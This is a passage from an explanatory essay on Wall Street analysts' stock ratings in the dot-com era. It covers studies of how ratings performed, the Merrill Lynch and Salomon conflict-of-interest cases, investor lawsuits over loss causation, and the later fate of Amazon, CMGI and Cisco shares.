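| 2000 and 2001 together, in the 2003 article | −7.06% | +13.44% |

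The estimate for 2000 shrank by almost two thirds between the working paper and the article. A milder 2001 cannot account for the lower two-year average. If the least favoured stocks had beaten the market by 48.66% in 2000, they would have had to trail it by about 22% in 2001 to bring the average down to 13.44%, but according to the article they beat it by 9.3% that year.

UC Davis' *Analysts Tied to Investment Banking More Often Urge Buys*, written after the Merrill Lynch case became public in April 2002, still gave the larger figures, 49% and −31%, as the findings of the forthcoming article. Barber and colleagues did not explain the change in their published summary. One reason may be that the bottom group was small. It averaged 211 companies worth 3% of the market in the decade before, and sells had since become rarer, so a few stocks or a change in the data could shift the result considerably.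 The 2003 figures are the ones to use, since the researchers settled on them. The 80-point gap for 2000 comes from the superseded estimate.

Both versions show that the advice failed badly. The least favoured stocks beat the most favoured by about 25 percentage points in 2000 and 16 in 2001, and did better in most months of both years. The gap was widest among technology companies, where the stocks analysts disliked rose while the sector fell sharply. It also appeared outside technology, so the collapse of internet shares can't fully explain it.

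### Small growth stocks or banking clients

Barber and colleagues traced the failure partly to the kind of stock analysts liked. The best-rated and worst-rated companies were both generally small, but the best-rated were growth stocks and the worst-rated were value stocks. Small growth stocks far outperformed small value stocks from 1996 to 1999, then underperformed them in 2000 and 2001. Analysts kept recommending small growth stocks after the reversal, and the preference that had made their earlier record look good began to hurt it.

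Another set of results supports this explanation but casts doubt on how general the failure was. In *Are Stars' Opinions Worth More?*, Fang and Yasuda (2005) tracked American ratings from 1994 to 2003, assuming the same starting sum in every recommendation. The returns below are for the roughly 92% of analysts who weren't stars, first as earned and then adjusted for the market, size and value. The adjusted figures are daily averages multiplied by 252 trading days.

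| Year | Buys | Holds and sells | Buys, adjusted | Holds and sells, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | −9.2% | −10.8% | +3.9% | −15.7% |
| 2001 | −2.9% | +2.6% | −0.1% | +3.0% |

In 2000 these buys did slightly better than the holds and sells, even before adjustment. In 2001 they did worse, but after adjustment neither group's return differed reliably from zero. One would expect this if the style of the stocks caused most of the poor returns.

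The two studies can disagree about 2000 because they compare different groups of stocks. Fang and Yasuda grouped holds with sells, and most of that group were holds. Barber and colleagues' bottom group included only stocks whose average rating was worse than a hold, and those few unpopular stocks seem to be the ones that did extremely well. Fang and Yasuda's figures for these years also deserve some caution because their data came from the I/B/E/S database. Other researchers later found that its ratings records for 1993 to 2002 had changed after the fact.

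If style explained everything, the analyst's employer shouldn't matter. *Comparing the stock recommendation performance of investment banks and independent research firms* (Barber, Lehavy and Trueman, 2007) found that buy recommendations from firms with no banking business earned 3.1 basis points (0.031 percentage points) a day more than those from investment banks. This is the gap of almost 8 percentage points a year mentioned earlier. Because the comparison uses abnormal returns, a general slump in one style of stock should account for little of the gap.

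Most of the gap between buy recommendations from independent firms and those from banks opened after the Nasdaq peaked. In that period, the independent firms' buys did 17 percentage points a year better, according to the University of Michigan's *Buying stocks?*, and almost 22 points better where the bank's buy followed a company's sale of new shares. For holds and sells, the banks had the better record.

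Together, these results suggest that banks were slow to downgrade. A bank that keeps fading companies on its buy list ends up with poor recommendations. In a rising market few companies are fading, so the habit costs clients little, which explains why the gap was concentrated after March 2000. Stubbornness could have the same effect, but it is harder to see why analysts who worked alongside bankers would have been more stubborn than analysts elsewhere, or why the gap would have been largest after share sales.

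Buy recommendations from investment banks outside the ten that signed the 2003 settlement also lagged. Lehavy argued that regulators might have had no good reason to treat the two groups differently when they required firms to distribute independent research. Barber told UC Davis that the study covered a short period and that the gap might not last under different rules.

Some evidence goes against the banking explanation. Bajari and Krainer (2004), in *An Empirical Model of Stock Analysts' Recommendations*, examined 12,719 ratings from 1998 to 2003 of companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large Nasdaq companies. Ratings depended most on public information about the companies and on what other analysts were saying. In most versions of the model, a banking deal between the analyst's firm and the company made no statistically significant difference. Bajari and Krainer compared ratings to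 a professor's grades. If everyone else gives the average student a B+, a professor who gives a C sends the wrong message. Likewise, analysts who want clients to understand them follow the prevailing standard.

Their test has limits, though. It included only companies that were in the index at the end of 2001, which leaves out those that had collapsed by then. Only 3.5% of the ratings came from a firm with a recent or upcoming deal with the company, while 81% came from firms that did some banking business with companies in the index. If hopes of future deals raised everyone's ratings, the increase would look like an industry norm rather than an effect of particular deals. The study also measured how high the ratings were and did not directly measure the returns on them.

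The growth tilt and the conflict of interest both seem to have mattered, and they overlap. Small growth companies are likely to need new capital, which makes them attractive banking clients. Barber and colleagues raised the possibility that banking was the reason for the tilt but left the question open. Based on the numbers, I think the growth tilt explains much of why buys in general did badly, while the banks' reluctance to downgrade explains why their buys did worse than other firms'.

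### Star analysts in 1999 and 2000

Each October the magazine *Institutional Investor* publishes a survey in which money managers vote for the best sell-side analysts. The winners, known as All-Americans, made up about 8% of analysts in Fang and Yasuda's data. They might have given better advice because they had a reputation to lose, or worse advice because banks used their fame to win deals. Some of the best-known analysts whom regulators later punished had been All-Americans.

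Fang and Yasuda grouped buy ratings by whether the analyst was a star and whether the analyst's employer was one of nine leading underwriters. Analysts counted as stars only from October of the year they were voted one until the following September, so a later vote couldn't change how their earlier ratings were classified.

| Analyst | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | $100 after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
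| Star, leading underwriter | +44.0% | −0.5% | −3.2% | $139 |
| Not a star, leading underwriter | +53.7% | −12.0% | −8.7% | $123 |
| Star, other firm | +43.8% | −2.7% | −6.4% | $131 |
| Not a star, other firm | +46.1% | −8.6% | −1.9% | $131 |

The lesser-known analysts at the leading underwriters had the best-performing buy recommendations of any group in 1999 and the worst in 2000. Someone judging analysts in December 1999 by that year's returns would have chosen the group whose picks were about to do worst. Part of the group's lead in 1999 came from the kind of stock they chose. Once Fang and Yasuda adjusted for size and value, their lead over the stars at the same banks was small enough to be chance. The gap in 2000 remained after the adjustment.

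The stars turned cautious sooner. At the leading underwriters, 54% of the stars' rating changes in 2000 were downgrades, compared with 45% for their colleagues. By 2001 the colleagues had caught up, and 47% of their ratings were holds or sells, against 40% for the stars. Fang and Yasuda thought this suggested that a personal reputation partly protects an analyst from the pressure to keep a client's rating high. But they couldn't separate this effect from ability, since the stars may just have noticed sooner that the market had turned.

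A dollar that followed the buys of stars at leading underwriters from January 1994 grew to $4.11 by the end of 2003, before trading costs, compared with $2.38 in the S&P 500. Theirs was the only one of the four groups whose buys reliably beat expectations after adjusting for size and value, by about 2.6% a year. The stars may well have been better than their lesser-known colleagues, but even over ten years the difference was not statistically significant. If the two groups had been equally good, a gap that large in market-adjusted returns would have turned up about one time in six.

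Hold and sell ratings from all four groups of analysts were useful. After the adjustment, the stocks each group rated hold or sell returned about 5 to 7% a year less than expected.

### Ratings and changes in ratings

Investors might benefit from a rating's level, if a "buy" is good news however long it has been in place, or from a change in the rating, if the news lies in the move from hold to buy. In *Ratings Changes, Ratings Levels, and the Predictive Value of Analysts' Recommendations* (2010), Barber, Lehavy and Trueman separated the two using about a million ratings from 1986 to 2006, a period that includes the crash and several years after the reforms. The figures below are abnormal returns after adjusting for the market, size, value and momentum, again annualized from daily averages.

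| How the stock came by its rating | Strong buy | Buy | Hold | Sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | +5.0% | +5.5% | +1.3% | −2.5% |
| New or repeated rating | +1.8% | +1.8% | 0.0% | −4.0% |
| Downgrade | none possible | −1.3% | −2.5% | −9.1% |

Both the rating and the direction of its last change mattered. Stocks that an analyst had just raised to "buy" returned nearly 7 percentage points a year more than stocks just cut to "buy" from "strong buy". Analysts very rarely upgrade a stock from "strong sell" to "sell", so the estimate for those upgrades is too uncertain to use.

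Brokerages typically define a buy as a stock they expect to rise over the next year or so, whatever the analyst thought of it last month. If analysts had kept to that definition, stocks upgraded to buy and stocks downgraded to buy should have done equally well. They didn't, so analysts must have been using the ratings more loosely than their firms' definitions allowed, and a downgrade to buy was a polite warning.

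Companies with better ratings or recent upgrades were also more likely to report profits above forecasts, and their share prices reacted accordingly. So the returns can't all have come from clients buying after a recommendation. Analysts either knew something the market didn't or interpreted public information better.

A dollar invested in 1986 in a strategy of buying every stock rated buy or strong buy and shorting every stock rated sell or strong sell would have grown to a little over $7 by the end of 2006. Limiting the strategy to stocks upgraded two steps to a buy or downgraded two steps to a sell would have produced more than $24. These figures exclude trading costs, which had wiped out the gains in the 2001 study. The researchers also tested the strategy on the same years in which they found the pattern, so an investor starting in 2007 could not have counted on similar growth.

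A 2004 study by Jegadeesh and colleagues reported that, after allowing for momentum in prices and earnings, changes in the consensus rating still predicted returns but its level did not. That study sorted stocks once a quarter and held them for six months. Barber, Lehavy and Trueman set out to check the result, measuring returns from the day of each rating, and found that buys beat sells at every level of momentum. The disagreement is largely about how quickly an investor acts on a rating, so the more pessimistic result is probably the right one for an ordinary investor who checks ratings a few times a year.

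The 2002 reforms may not have made ratings more profitable at first. In 2003, stocks rated hold or sell did about as well as expected or better, after lagging for years. Fang and Yasuda suspected that the new requirement to publish the distribution of ratings had worked like a quota, leading analysts to issue sell ratings without much conviction. But this was only one year, and shares of battered companies rebounded during it, so even sell ratings made with full conviction in 2002 would have looked bad.

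Analysts' ratings seem to have done badly again in the 2009 rebound. *Academic Study*, a blog post on Crossing Wall Street, quotes a report on analysts' performance in which their favorite stocks did worse relative to their least favorite during that spring's global rally than at any other time the report covered. This is thin evidence, but it matches 2000 and 2001. Ratings do worst when the market changes direction, because analysts tend to prefer stocks that have been doing well.

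Since the settlement, many analysts have begun naming a "top pick", the buy-rated stock they have most confidence in. *Who Benefits from Analyst "Top Picks"?* (Birru, Gokkaya and colleagues, 2020) found that top picks had more investment value than ordinary buys, even though the companies were more likely to be investment banking clients. Macro Hive's *do analysts top pick recommendations make money* puts the excess return at about 17% a year for top picks and 6.5% for buys. Some top picks seemed to serve the bank's interests more than investors', and small investors, unlike institutions, couldn't tell which ones.

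## When the published rating was not the analyst's own view

Returns show whether a rating turned out right, but not whether the analyst believed it. Suppose three analysts publish a "buy" on a share that costs $20, and it falls to $5, so clients who followed any of them lose 75%. The first analyst had worked through the accounts and expected $26, which was an honest error. The second had carelessly copied the company's sales forecast without checking it. The third was insincere and published the buy while privately expecting $10.

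American law draws similar lines. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled on a suit against Omnicare, which had told share buyers it believed its contracts were legal. The government later accused the company of taking kickbacks. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement, even if investors can prove it wrong. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a company can be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if it left out important facts about how thoroughly it had looked into the matter. Omissions matter because an opinion can imply something about how the speaker formed it, according to the ABA Journal's *Misleading corporate statements of opinion can be basis for investor suits*. For example, "We believe our contracts are legal" suggests that someone checked whether they were.

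The Omnicare ruling concerned the documents companies file to sell shares, and it came years after the analysts' cases. But brokerage rules already required a reasonable basis for every recommendation, so an analyst who did careless research broke them even if he was sincere. Light Reading's *Former Salomon Smith Barney analyst gets hit with another lawsuit* reports that Salomon Smith Barney conceded it had no basis for some of its 2001 advice on the telecom company Winstar. The NASD fined the brokerage $5 million.

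Insincerity is much harder to prove, because outsiders rarely learn what an analyst privately thinks. In 2002 the New York attorney general's office published internal e-mails from Merrill Lynch's internet research group, headed by Henry Blodget, who had become famous for a price target on Amazon. The e-mails became the core of the SEC's *Complaint* against him, filed in April 2003.

### Merrill's scale and the banking business

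Merrill's ratings had a fairly exact meaning.

| Rating | Expected change in the share price |
|---|---|
| 1, buy | Rise of more than 20% |
| 2, accumulate | Rise of 10% to 20% |
| 3, neutral | Between a 10% fall and a 10% rise |
| 4, reduce | Fall of 10% to 20% |
| 5, sell | Fall of more than 20% |

Each stock had one rating for the next twelve months and another for the period after that. A "3-1" meant the analyst expected little movement for a year and a rise of more than 20% in the longer term. None of the reports the SEC objected to included the percentages behind the ratings.

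Blodget gave no internet stock a 4 or a 5, the two lowest ratings, between 1999 and 2001, and rarely used a 3 until late 2000. In September 2000 a junior analyst told a client's managers that the ratings ran from 1 to 5, "but we don't cover anything below a 3". Honest selection may explain part of this pattern, since the research group vetoed banking deals when it couldn't support a favourable rating. But selection can't explain why the ratings stayed favourable after the shares had lost most of their value.

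The group also spent much of its time on banking. Soon after joining Merrill in early 1999, Blodget described one week's schedule as 85% banking and 15% research, and warned that the analysts' reputation might suffer. When asked in November 2000 to list the group's contributions to banking, Blodget counted more than 52 completed or possible deals, and estimated that the deals the group had worked on over the previous year had brought Merrill about $115 million. Managers took these contributions into account when they set analysts' pay.

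Some people at Merrill objected. Blodget threatened in an e-mail to start calling the stocks "like we see them", whatever the business consequences (CNN/Money, 2002). A research manager wrote in October 2000 about "how much we bend backwards to accommodate banking", according to the NASD's *Letter of Acceptance, Waiver and Consent*, its settlement with the firm.

The following month an analyst drafted a note cutting three wireless internet companies, Aether, InfoSpace and OpenWave, from 1-1 to 2-1. Merrill's bankers argued against the Aether cut, and then Aether's managers did too. In December Merrill downgraded the other two and left Aether at 1-1. Aether's managers may have had good arguments, but the analyst had already told colleagues that if banking was the top concern, they should all agree on that.

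### GoTo.com

GoTo.com ran a search service in which advertisers bid for places in the results and paid for each click. In September 2000 Merrill won the job of arranging a private share sale for GoTo.com's European subsidiary, and prepared to start covering the company in connection with that deal.

On 16 November Blodget asked a junior analyst for an "honest take" on the stock and suggested a 2-2. The analyst saw "no reason to own" it at 54 times expected 2002 profits and thought it could fall. In an e-mail, the analyst protested that a 2-2, given to avoid annoying GoTo's finance chief, would lead Merrill's brokers to put small savers' retirement money into the shares. The analyst added that without banking the rating would be a 3-2. Research managers also wanted a 3-2. A banker replied that the plan had been to publish a 3-1 once the share reached $10, and that nobody wanted to see a 3-2.

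GoTo also had a say in its coverage. Its managers told Merrill they were comfortable with a 3-1 rating, and CNN/Money (2002) reported the attorney general's claim that Merrill sent them draft reports for approval. The managers also complained about the forecasts, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Overture’s ‘Victim’ Role in Merrill Controversy Open to Interpretation*, and the date when GoTo was expected to become profitable moved from early 2003 to some time in 2002.

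| Date in 2001 | Share price | Published rating | Private e-mails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | About $10 | 3-1 | Asked what was interesting about GoTo "except banking fees", Blodget answers "nothin" |
| 25 April | $11.57 | 2-1, target $18–19 | None cited |
| 6 May | $21.92 | 2-1 | Blodget calls the share price "overdone" |
| 22 May | $23.90 | 2-1, "attractive" | None cited |
| 25 May | $22.75 | 2-1 | GoTo leans towards another underwriter; hours later the group drafts a downgrade |
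| 6 June | $23.78 | 3-1 | None cited |

The price for 6 May, a Sunday, is the previous Friday's close.

The SEC called the reports of 11 January, 22 May and 23 May fraudulent because they contradicted what the analysts were telling one another by e-mail. The stock had roughly doubled by May, so a client who bought on the January report would have done much better than one who saw the doubts in those e-mails and stayed away.

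Neither the analysts' private view nor the published one predicted the rise. A 3 for the first twelve months meant a change of no more than 10% either way, but the price more than doubled in less than five months. The 25 April report rated the stock a 2, although its target of $18 to $19 was 56% to 64% above the price. That meant a 1 on Merrill's scale, unless the target was for more than a year ahead.

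GoTo changed its name to Overture Services, and Yahoo bought it in 2003. Each Overture share became 0.6108 of a Yahoo share plus $4.75 in cash (Yahoo!, 2003). *Yahoo! to buy Overture* (La Monica, 2003) valued the offer at about $24.41 a share, using closing prices from just before the July announcement. The value shareholders received depended on Yahoo's share price when the deal closed on 7 October.

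Someone who had bought at $10 in January 2001 was up about 144% at $24.41, so even the long-term "buy" had turned out right. La Monica's figures also imply a price of about $27.30 at the end of 2002, when the Nasdaq was down 46% over two years. Someone who bought on 22 May 2001, on a report that called the stock attractive, was up only about 2% at the offer price. The SEC called both the January and May reports fraudulent, so a stock's later return doesn't prove whether the analyst recommended it in good faith.

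The e-mails leave some room for doubt. Merrill said they were fragments of a continuing conversation, not its conclusions. "Nothin" is a one-word reply to a teasing question, and the January rating was only one step, on the long-term scale, above what the junior analyst and the research managers had wanted. The sequence in May and June is harder to explain away. On 6 May Blodget thought the price was too high, yet the group kept recommending the stock until GoTo was about to give its business to another bank. The downgrade was probably close to what the analysts believed, but they had held it back while Merrill still hoped for the deal.

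### InfoSpace and the other stocks

InfoSpace, which supplied content and services to websites and mobile phone companies, is the best-known example of a stock that had a top rating while the analyst privately held it in contempt. Merrill rated it 1-1 for almost all of 2000 and kept it on a list of fifteen favourite stocks from March to December. The price fell from $140 in late January to $13.81 on 11 December, the day Merrill cut the rating to 2-1.

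In June Blodget wrote of "enormous skepticism" about InfoSpace. On 10 July Go2Net, which was negotiating to sell itself to InfoSpace, asked Merrill to advise it. The next day Merrill repeated its 1-1 rating on InfoSpace. Two days later Blodget called the stock a "powder keg", though a colleague who also covered it replied that the long-term story still held.

On 20 October a Merrill broker asked about the $100 target on a stock trading in the $20s. Blodget told the lead analyst to reset the target and take "this piece of junk" off whatever list it was on. Later that morning, after hearing that the company's annual report was better than a news story had suggested, Blodget proposed a target of "$30 or something". From a price in the low $20s, that implied a rise of more than 20%, which was still a buy on Merrill's scale. The famous insult is therefore strong evidence that Blodget disbelieved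 the published target, which was more than three times the one he proposed, but weaker evidence than it looks that he disbelieved the rating.

The e-mails about four other companies vary in how directly they contradict the published rating.

| Company | Private view | Later published rating |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Capital Group | 5 October 2000, share at $12–15: "Going to 5" | 10 November: 2-2 |
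| LifeMinders | 4 December 2000, share at $4: "can't believe" how bad it is | 21 December: 2-1 |
| Excite@Home | 29 January 2001, share at about $8: the business is "falling apart" | 8 March: 2-2 |
| Homestore.com | 6 May 2001, share at $34.70: "overdone" | 10 May: 1-1 |

Internet Capital Group is the clearest case, because Blodget named a price. He predicted a fall from $12–15 to $5, a loss of 58% to 67%, which called for a rating of 5, but Merrill published a 2. An insult such as the one about LifeMinders is vaguer, since people can despise a company and still think its shares are cheap. The SEC also objected to some reports that came out before the e-mails it cited, and Blodget may have changed his mind in between.

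The SEC accused Blodget of aiding fraud only over GoTo, the one stock in the group that had risen strongly. It treated his reports on the other six companies as breaches of brokerage rules. In its case against Merrill, it also called the InfoSpace reports fraudulent. The SEC did not explain these distinctions, but they don't match the size of investors' losses. Internet Capital Group, for example, fell 95% between its peak in early 2000 and that November, yet the SEC did not call the reports on it fraudulent.

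Blodget paid a $2 million penalty, gave up another $2 million, and accepted a permanent ban from working for any broker, dealer or investment adviser, according to the SEC (2003). He settled "without admitting or denying" the allegations, so no court tested them. Merrill's later silence about the findings is not evidence that they were true, because its settlement with the NASD barred it from denying them publicly.

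These cases can't show how common insincere ratings were, because investigators chose the worst e-mails from a few prominent research groups. According to the SEC's *Federal Court Approves Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2003), investigators alleged fraudulent research at three of the ten firms in the wider settlement, and exaggerated or poorly supported research at eight, including those three.

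### Jack Grubman

Jack Grubman covered telecom companies at Salomon Smith Barney, part of Citigroup. According to the SEC's *Complaint* against Grubman, Salomon earned more than $790 million in banking fees from those companies between 1999 and 2001. Grubman's own pay, including severance, came to more than $67.5 million by the time he left in August 2002.

Grubman contradicted his published rating of one client, Focal Communications, more directly than Blodget did in any of his e-mails. On 21 February 2001 Salomon repeated its "buy" on Focal, with a $30 target when the share price was $15.50. Focal complained about the note, and in an e-mail that day Grubman threatened to give the stock its "proper rating (ie 4 not even 3)" and added that every smart professional investor expected it to go to zero. By the end of April the share price was $6.48. Salomon cut its target to $15 but kept the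 buy rating until August.

Grubman also wanted to downgrade six companies. After Winstar went bankrupt that April, he told the bankers that the six, including Focal, "must not remain buys". The head of investment banking told him to leave the ratings alone because downgrades would anger the companies. The first of the six downgrades came in June and the last in November.

The pay system rewarded this behaviour. Investment bankers ranked Grubman first among the firm's analysts in 2000. The brokers who dealt with individual customers ranked him last in both 2000 and 2001. In a January 2001 e-mail, Grubman wrote that reviews never much worried him, given how much his work earned the firm in commissions and banking fees.

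Grubman had rated AT&T neutral since 1995. He raised it to a buy in November 1999, after Sanford Weill, Citigroup's chairman and an AT&T director, asked for a "fresh look". During the review, Grubman asked Weill to help get his children into a sought-after Manhattan preschool. The children got in, Citigroup pledged $1 million to the school's parent institution, and Salomon earned $63 million as a lead underwriter of AT&T's wireless business. Grubman later told a friend that he had used Weill to get the children in and then returned to his "normal negative self" on AT&T.

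That sounds like an admission, though it could have been a boast. The SEC objected that Grubman had hidden facts that compromised his objectivity on AT&T, which is a fault whether or not he believed the rating. The fraud allegations concerned Focal and another client, Metromedia Fiber, not the AT&T report. The SEC announced that Grubman had settled for $15 million and a permanent industry ban, also without admitting or denying the allegations.

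### Why investors struggled to recover their losses

Investors filed some 140 class actions against Merrill, covering 27 internet companies, within weeks of the e-mails' release in April 2002. The cases on 24/7 Media and Interliant went first, and federal judge Milton Pollack dismissed them in June 2003, describing the investors as "high-risk speculators", according to LawFuel.

The appeal led to the Second Circuit's *Lentell v. Merrill Lynch & Co. Inc* (2005). The court assumed for argument's sake that Merrill's analysts hadn't believed their ratings, but the investors still lost. In a securities fraud suit, they had to show that the deception led them to buy, which Merrill didn't contest at that stage. They also had to show loss causation, meaning that the price later fell because of what the deception hid.

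Suppose an investor pays $45 for a share that would have cost $42 without the insincere ratings, and it falls to $3. The investor loses $42, but would have lost $39 even at the lower price. On that view the ratings cost the investor at most $3, and the collapse of internet stocks caused the rest of the loss. The court wanted facts, though not an exact figure, that would let someone separate the effect of the ratings from the risks Merrill had disclosed, and the investors offered none.

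The risks were visible because every report gave the stock a "D", Merrill's highest risk rating, and the financial figures, which the investors didn't dispute, showed repeated losses. The court reasoned that a "buy" could misstate only whether Merrill sincerely held that opinion. The investors therefore needed to show that the price fell because the market learned the opinion was false.

The investors pointed to Merrill's downgrades, but a downgrade doesn't reveal that the earlier rating was insincere. Such suits had to begin within a year of discovering the fraud, and Pollack had ruled that press articles about analysts' conflicts gave enough warning years before. The appeals court disagreed, because a conflict of interest creates an opportunity for fraud but isn't itself evidence of it. The investors won that point by arguing that nobody could have known about the false ratings until April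 2002, but this argument also worked against them. 24/7 Media had already fallen to 53 cents by the end of 2000, so the disclosure in 2002 couldn't have caused that fall.

The ruling leaves open how much harm the ratings did. Someone who would never have bought without the "buy" lost the whole $42 in the ordinary sense, but the law holds the analyst responsible only for the risk the rating concealed. The investors argued that the ratings had inflated the market price for everybody, and didn't claim to have read Merrill's reports. An investor who claimed to have relied on the advice personally could fare better, at least outside court. One InfoSpace investor who blamed Blodget's buy rating had already obtained $400,000 from Merrill in arbitration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brokers May Face More Suits Amid Probe*, and that claim became the basis of the New York investigation.

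Suits of this kind have since become harder to bring. On 26 June 2026 the same appeals court rejected a claim against the drug developer Anavex, whose shares rose 5.8% on the day the alleged truth came out and fell later. Restey and Ganesh (2026), in *Second Circuit Expands Loss Causation Pleading Requirements*, read the decision as requiring investors to explain any delay before the price falls, and to plead still more if the market was falling at the same time. They write for Skadden, the law firm that defended Merrill in 2005. On their reading, a buyer of internet shares in 2000 would have an even weaker case today, because those shares fell along with the market and long before the e-mails became public.

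## What became of the recommended companies

Three of the best-known recommendations of the late 1990s were Amazon, the network equipment maker Cisco and the internet holding company CMGI. In January 2000 all three looked like great successes. Over the next 25 years Amazon's shares multiplied in value, Cisco's only got back to their old peak, and CMGI's lost almost all their value.

Comparing old share prices with new ones requires adjusting for splits. In a two-for-one split, every holder ends up with twice as many shares, each worth half as much, so a $300 price target becomes $150. A reverse split merges shares and raises the price of each.

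### Amazon

On 16 December 1998 Henry Blodget, then at the brokerage CIBC Oppenheimer, raised his twelve-month price target for Amazon to $400. The shares had been trading at $242.75 (Sorkin, 2006, *Is Google a Good Candidate for Rational Exuberance?*), and they rose 19% that day (CNNfn, 1998, *Amazon soars on $400 target*). The next day Jonathan Cohen of Merrill Lynch told his firm's brokers that his target was $50 (CBS News, *The Amazon.com Debate, Round II*).

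Each Amazon share held in December 1998 became six after two splits in 1999, and 120 after a twenty-for-one split in 2022. The table is for a client who bought at the close on the day of Blodget's call. Most of the later prices come from *Amazon Hits New High* (Elfenbein, 2009), *Amazon Breaks $1,600* (Elfenbein, 2013), and *Amazon shares close at record high* (CNNMoney, 2009).

| Date | Share price then | Value of one December 1998 share | $10,000 investment |
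|---|---|---|---|
| 16 December 1998 | $289 | $289 | $10,000 |
| 10 December 1999 | $106.69 | $640 | $22,200 |
| Autumn 2001 | About $6 | $36 | $1,250 |
| 23 October 2009 | $118.49 | $711 | $24,600 |
| 7 January 2013 | $266.66 | $1,600 | $55,400 |
| End of 2025 | About $230 | $27,600 | $955,000 |

Blodget was right within the period he had set. The price passed $400 within three weeks, and in early January 2000 it was the equivalent of $536. His forecast may have caused some of the rise, since the price moved almost a third of the way to his target on the first day. Cohen's $50 target looked absurd for more than two years, but by the autumn of 2001 the price was well below it. A client who took Cohen's advice avoided an 88% loss but missed a later gain of about 95 times the original stake.

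Someone who bought at the closing peak in December 1999 had to wait almost ten years to break even. Elfenbein pointed out that this buyer had still done better than the S&P 500, which fell about 23%, excluding dividends, over the same decade. By the end of 2025 the investment was worth about 43 times its original value, a return of 15.5% a year.

### CMGI

CMGI bought stakes in internet companies. Merrill, which Blodget had since joined, began covering it on 20 December 1999 with an accumulate/buy rating and a $300 target, and the shares rose to $240 in after-hours trading, according to CNNfn's *Monday’s after-hours trading* (1999). The target was 35% above that day's closing price of about $222.

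CMGI took two weeks to reach its target, and it rose to $326 in the surge described in InternetNews' *Net Stocks Soar Higher After Rough Ride*. The shares split two for one on 11 January 2000. Adjusted for the split, the target was $150 and the highest close, on 3 January, was $163.22. A year later the price had fallen 96.5%, according to InternetNews' *CMGI’s Long, Cold Winter*, and by June 2002 it was under a dollar.

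Even articles about analysts get stock splits wrong. IR Impact's *Behind enemy lines* compares Blodget's unadjusted $300 target with a split-adjusted share price of $120 to $160, which makes him appear to have promised that the price would at least nearly double.

Two later rounds of reverse splitting, in 2007 and 2023, turned about 93 of the January 2000 shares into one. Digrin's *Steel Connect, Inc. Common Stoc (STCN)*, which lists the splits under the company's later name, gives a last price of $12.18. An investor who held on from June 2002 lost most of what was left, even though $12.18 is above that month's share price. Blodget's target is equivalent to $14,000 per final share. The company became a wholly owned subsidiary of Steel Partners on 2 January 2025, according to a Steel Connect filing. Apart from any dividends, $10,000 invested at $240 in December 1999 had shrunk to about $11.

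### Cisco

Cisco first closed above its dot-com peak of $80.06, reached on 27 March 2000, when it closed at $80.25 on 10 December 2025, according to CNBC's *Cisco's stock closes at record for first time since dot-com peak* (2025). At that peak it was the most valuable company in the world, worth more than $550 billion. Sherwood News' *After a quarter century, Cisco surpasses dot-com bubble closing high* reports that analysts then expected sales to grow by more than 35% in each of the next two years, and that one forecast a value of $1 trillion. Instead, sales shrank in financial years 2002 and 2003, and the share price fell by nearly 90%.

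The analysts were broadly right about Cisco's business in the long run. Revenue has nearly quintupled since 1999 and earnings per share have grown eightfold, according to Slashdot's *Cisco Stock Hits New All-Time High* (2025). But at the peak, buyers were paying more than 200 times earnings. The share price ended where it began because the price-earnings ratio fell to an eighth of its starting level, which offset all the growth in earnings.

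The share price also overstates Cisco's recovery, because the company has bought back many of its own shares and each remaining share is a claim on a larger part of the business. In December 2025 the whole company was still worth about $250 billion less than at its peak.

Earlier buyers did much better. Cisco's shares rose about 4,000% between the end of 1994 and the peak, so someone who bought at the start and held through the crash still had roughly four times their original stake at the bottom in 2002.

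### Opportunity cost

Getting back to the old price after 25 years is a loss, because the money could have been invested elsewhere. Economists call the return on the best alternative an investment's opportunity cost.

The obvious alternative to buying Cisco was a fund that tracked the S&P 500. Compounding the yearly figures in Glen Bradford's *S&P 500 Historical Returns by Year (1928–2025)* gives growth of about 7.5 times from the end of 1999 to the end of 2025, or 8% a year with dividends. Starting at the index's peak in March 2000 lowers that only slightly. When Cisco broke even, $1,000 put into the index on the day Cisco peaked had become a little over $7,000, while the same amount in Cisco was worth $1,002 before dividends. Cisco has paid dividends since 2011, but they close only a small part of the gap.

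American consumer prices rose by about 90% over the period, so a Cisco share would have needed to reach roughly $150 to match the buying power of $80 in March 2000. Fortune (2026) reported a record of $119.36 the following May, still well short of that.

The same comparison applies to a whole list of recommendations. Suppose an analyst names ten stocks, and a client puts $100 into each. Nine lose 95% and one rises to twenty times its starting price.

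- The nine failures are worth 9 × $5 = $45.
- The winner is worth 20 × $100 = $2,000.
- The total is $2,045, slightly more than double the $1,000 invested.

That return works out to 2.9% a year over 25 years, barely ahead of inflation. At 8% a year, the index would have turned the same $1,000 into about $6,850. To match the index, the one winner would have had to rise 68-fold instead of twentyfold.

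Amazon did rise that much for people who bought early enough. If the tenth stock was Amazon, bought at the close on the day of Blodget's target, and the other nine lost 95%, the list was worth about $9,600 at the end of 2025, similar to what an index fund would have returned over those 27 years. If the client bought Amazon at its peak a year later, with the same losses on the other nine, the list was worth about $4,350, compared with about $7,500 for the index fund. So Amazon could make up for the other nine stocks, but only just, and only if the client bought it before most of the boom.

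### How few companies make the money

Hendrik Bessembinder, a finance professor at Arizona State University, measured how unusual such winners are in *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (2026), which covers 29,754 American stocks from 1926 to 2025. The market as a whole returned 10.1% a year and Treasury bills 3.3%, but the median stock lost 6.9% over its life on the market. The average stock gained more than 30,000%. The average is so far above the median because a stock can't lose more than 100% but can gain any amount.

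He also calculated how much each company made for its shareholders beyond what Treasury bills would have paid. About 59% of companies made less than bills. The entire net gain of $91 trillion came from 1,082 companies, or 3.7%, and half of it came from 46 of them. Amazon is one of five companies that together produced 21.4% of the total. In his 2018 study, which used data through 2016, it took 89 companies to make up half. *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*, from the W. P. Carey School of Business, summarises a study of 1991 to 2020 in which 57.4% of stocks outside the US also did worse than American Treasury bills.

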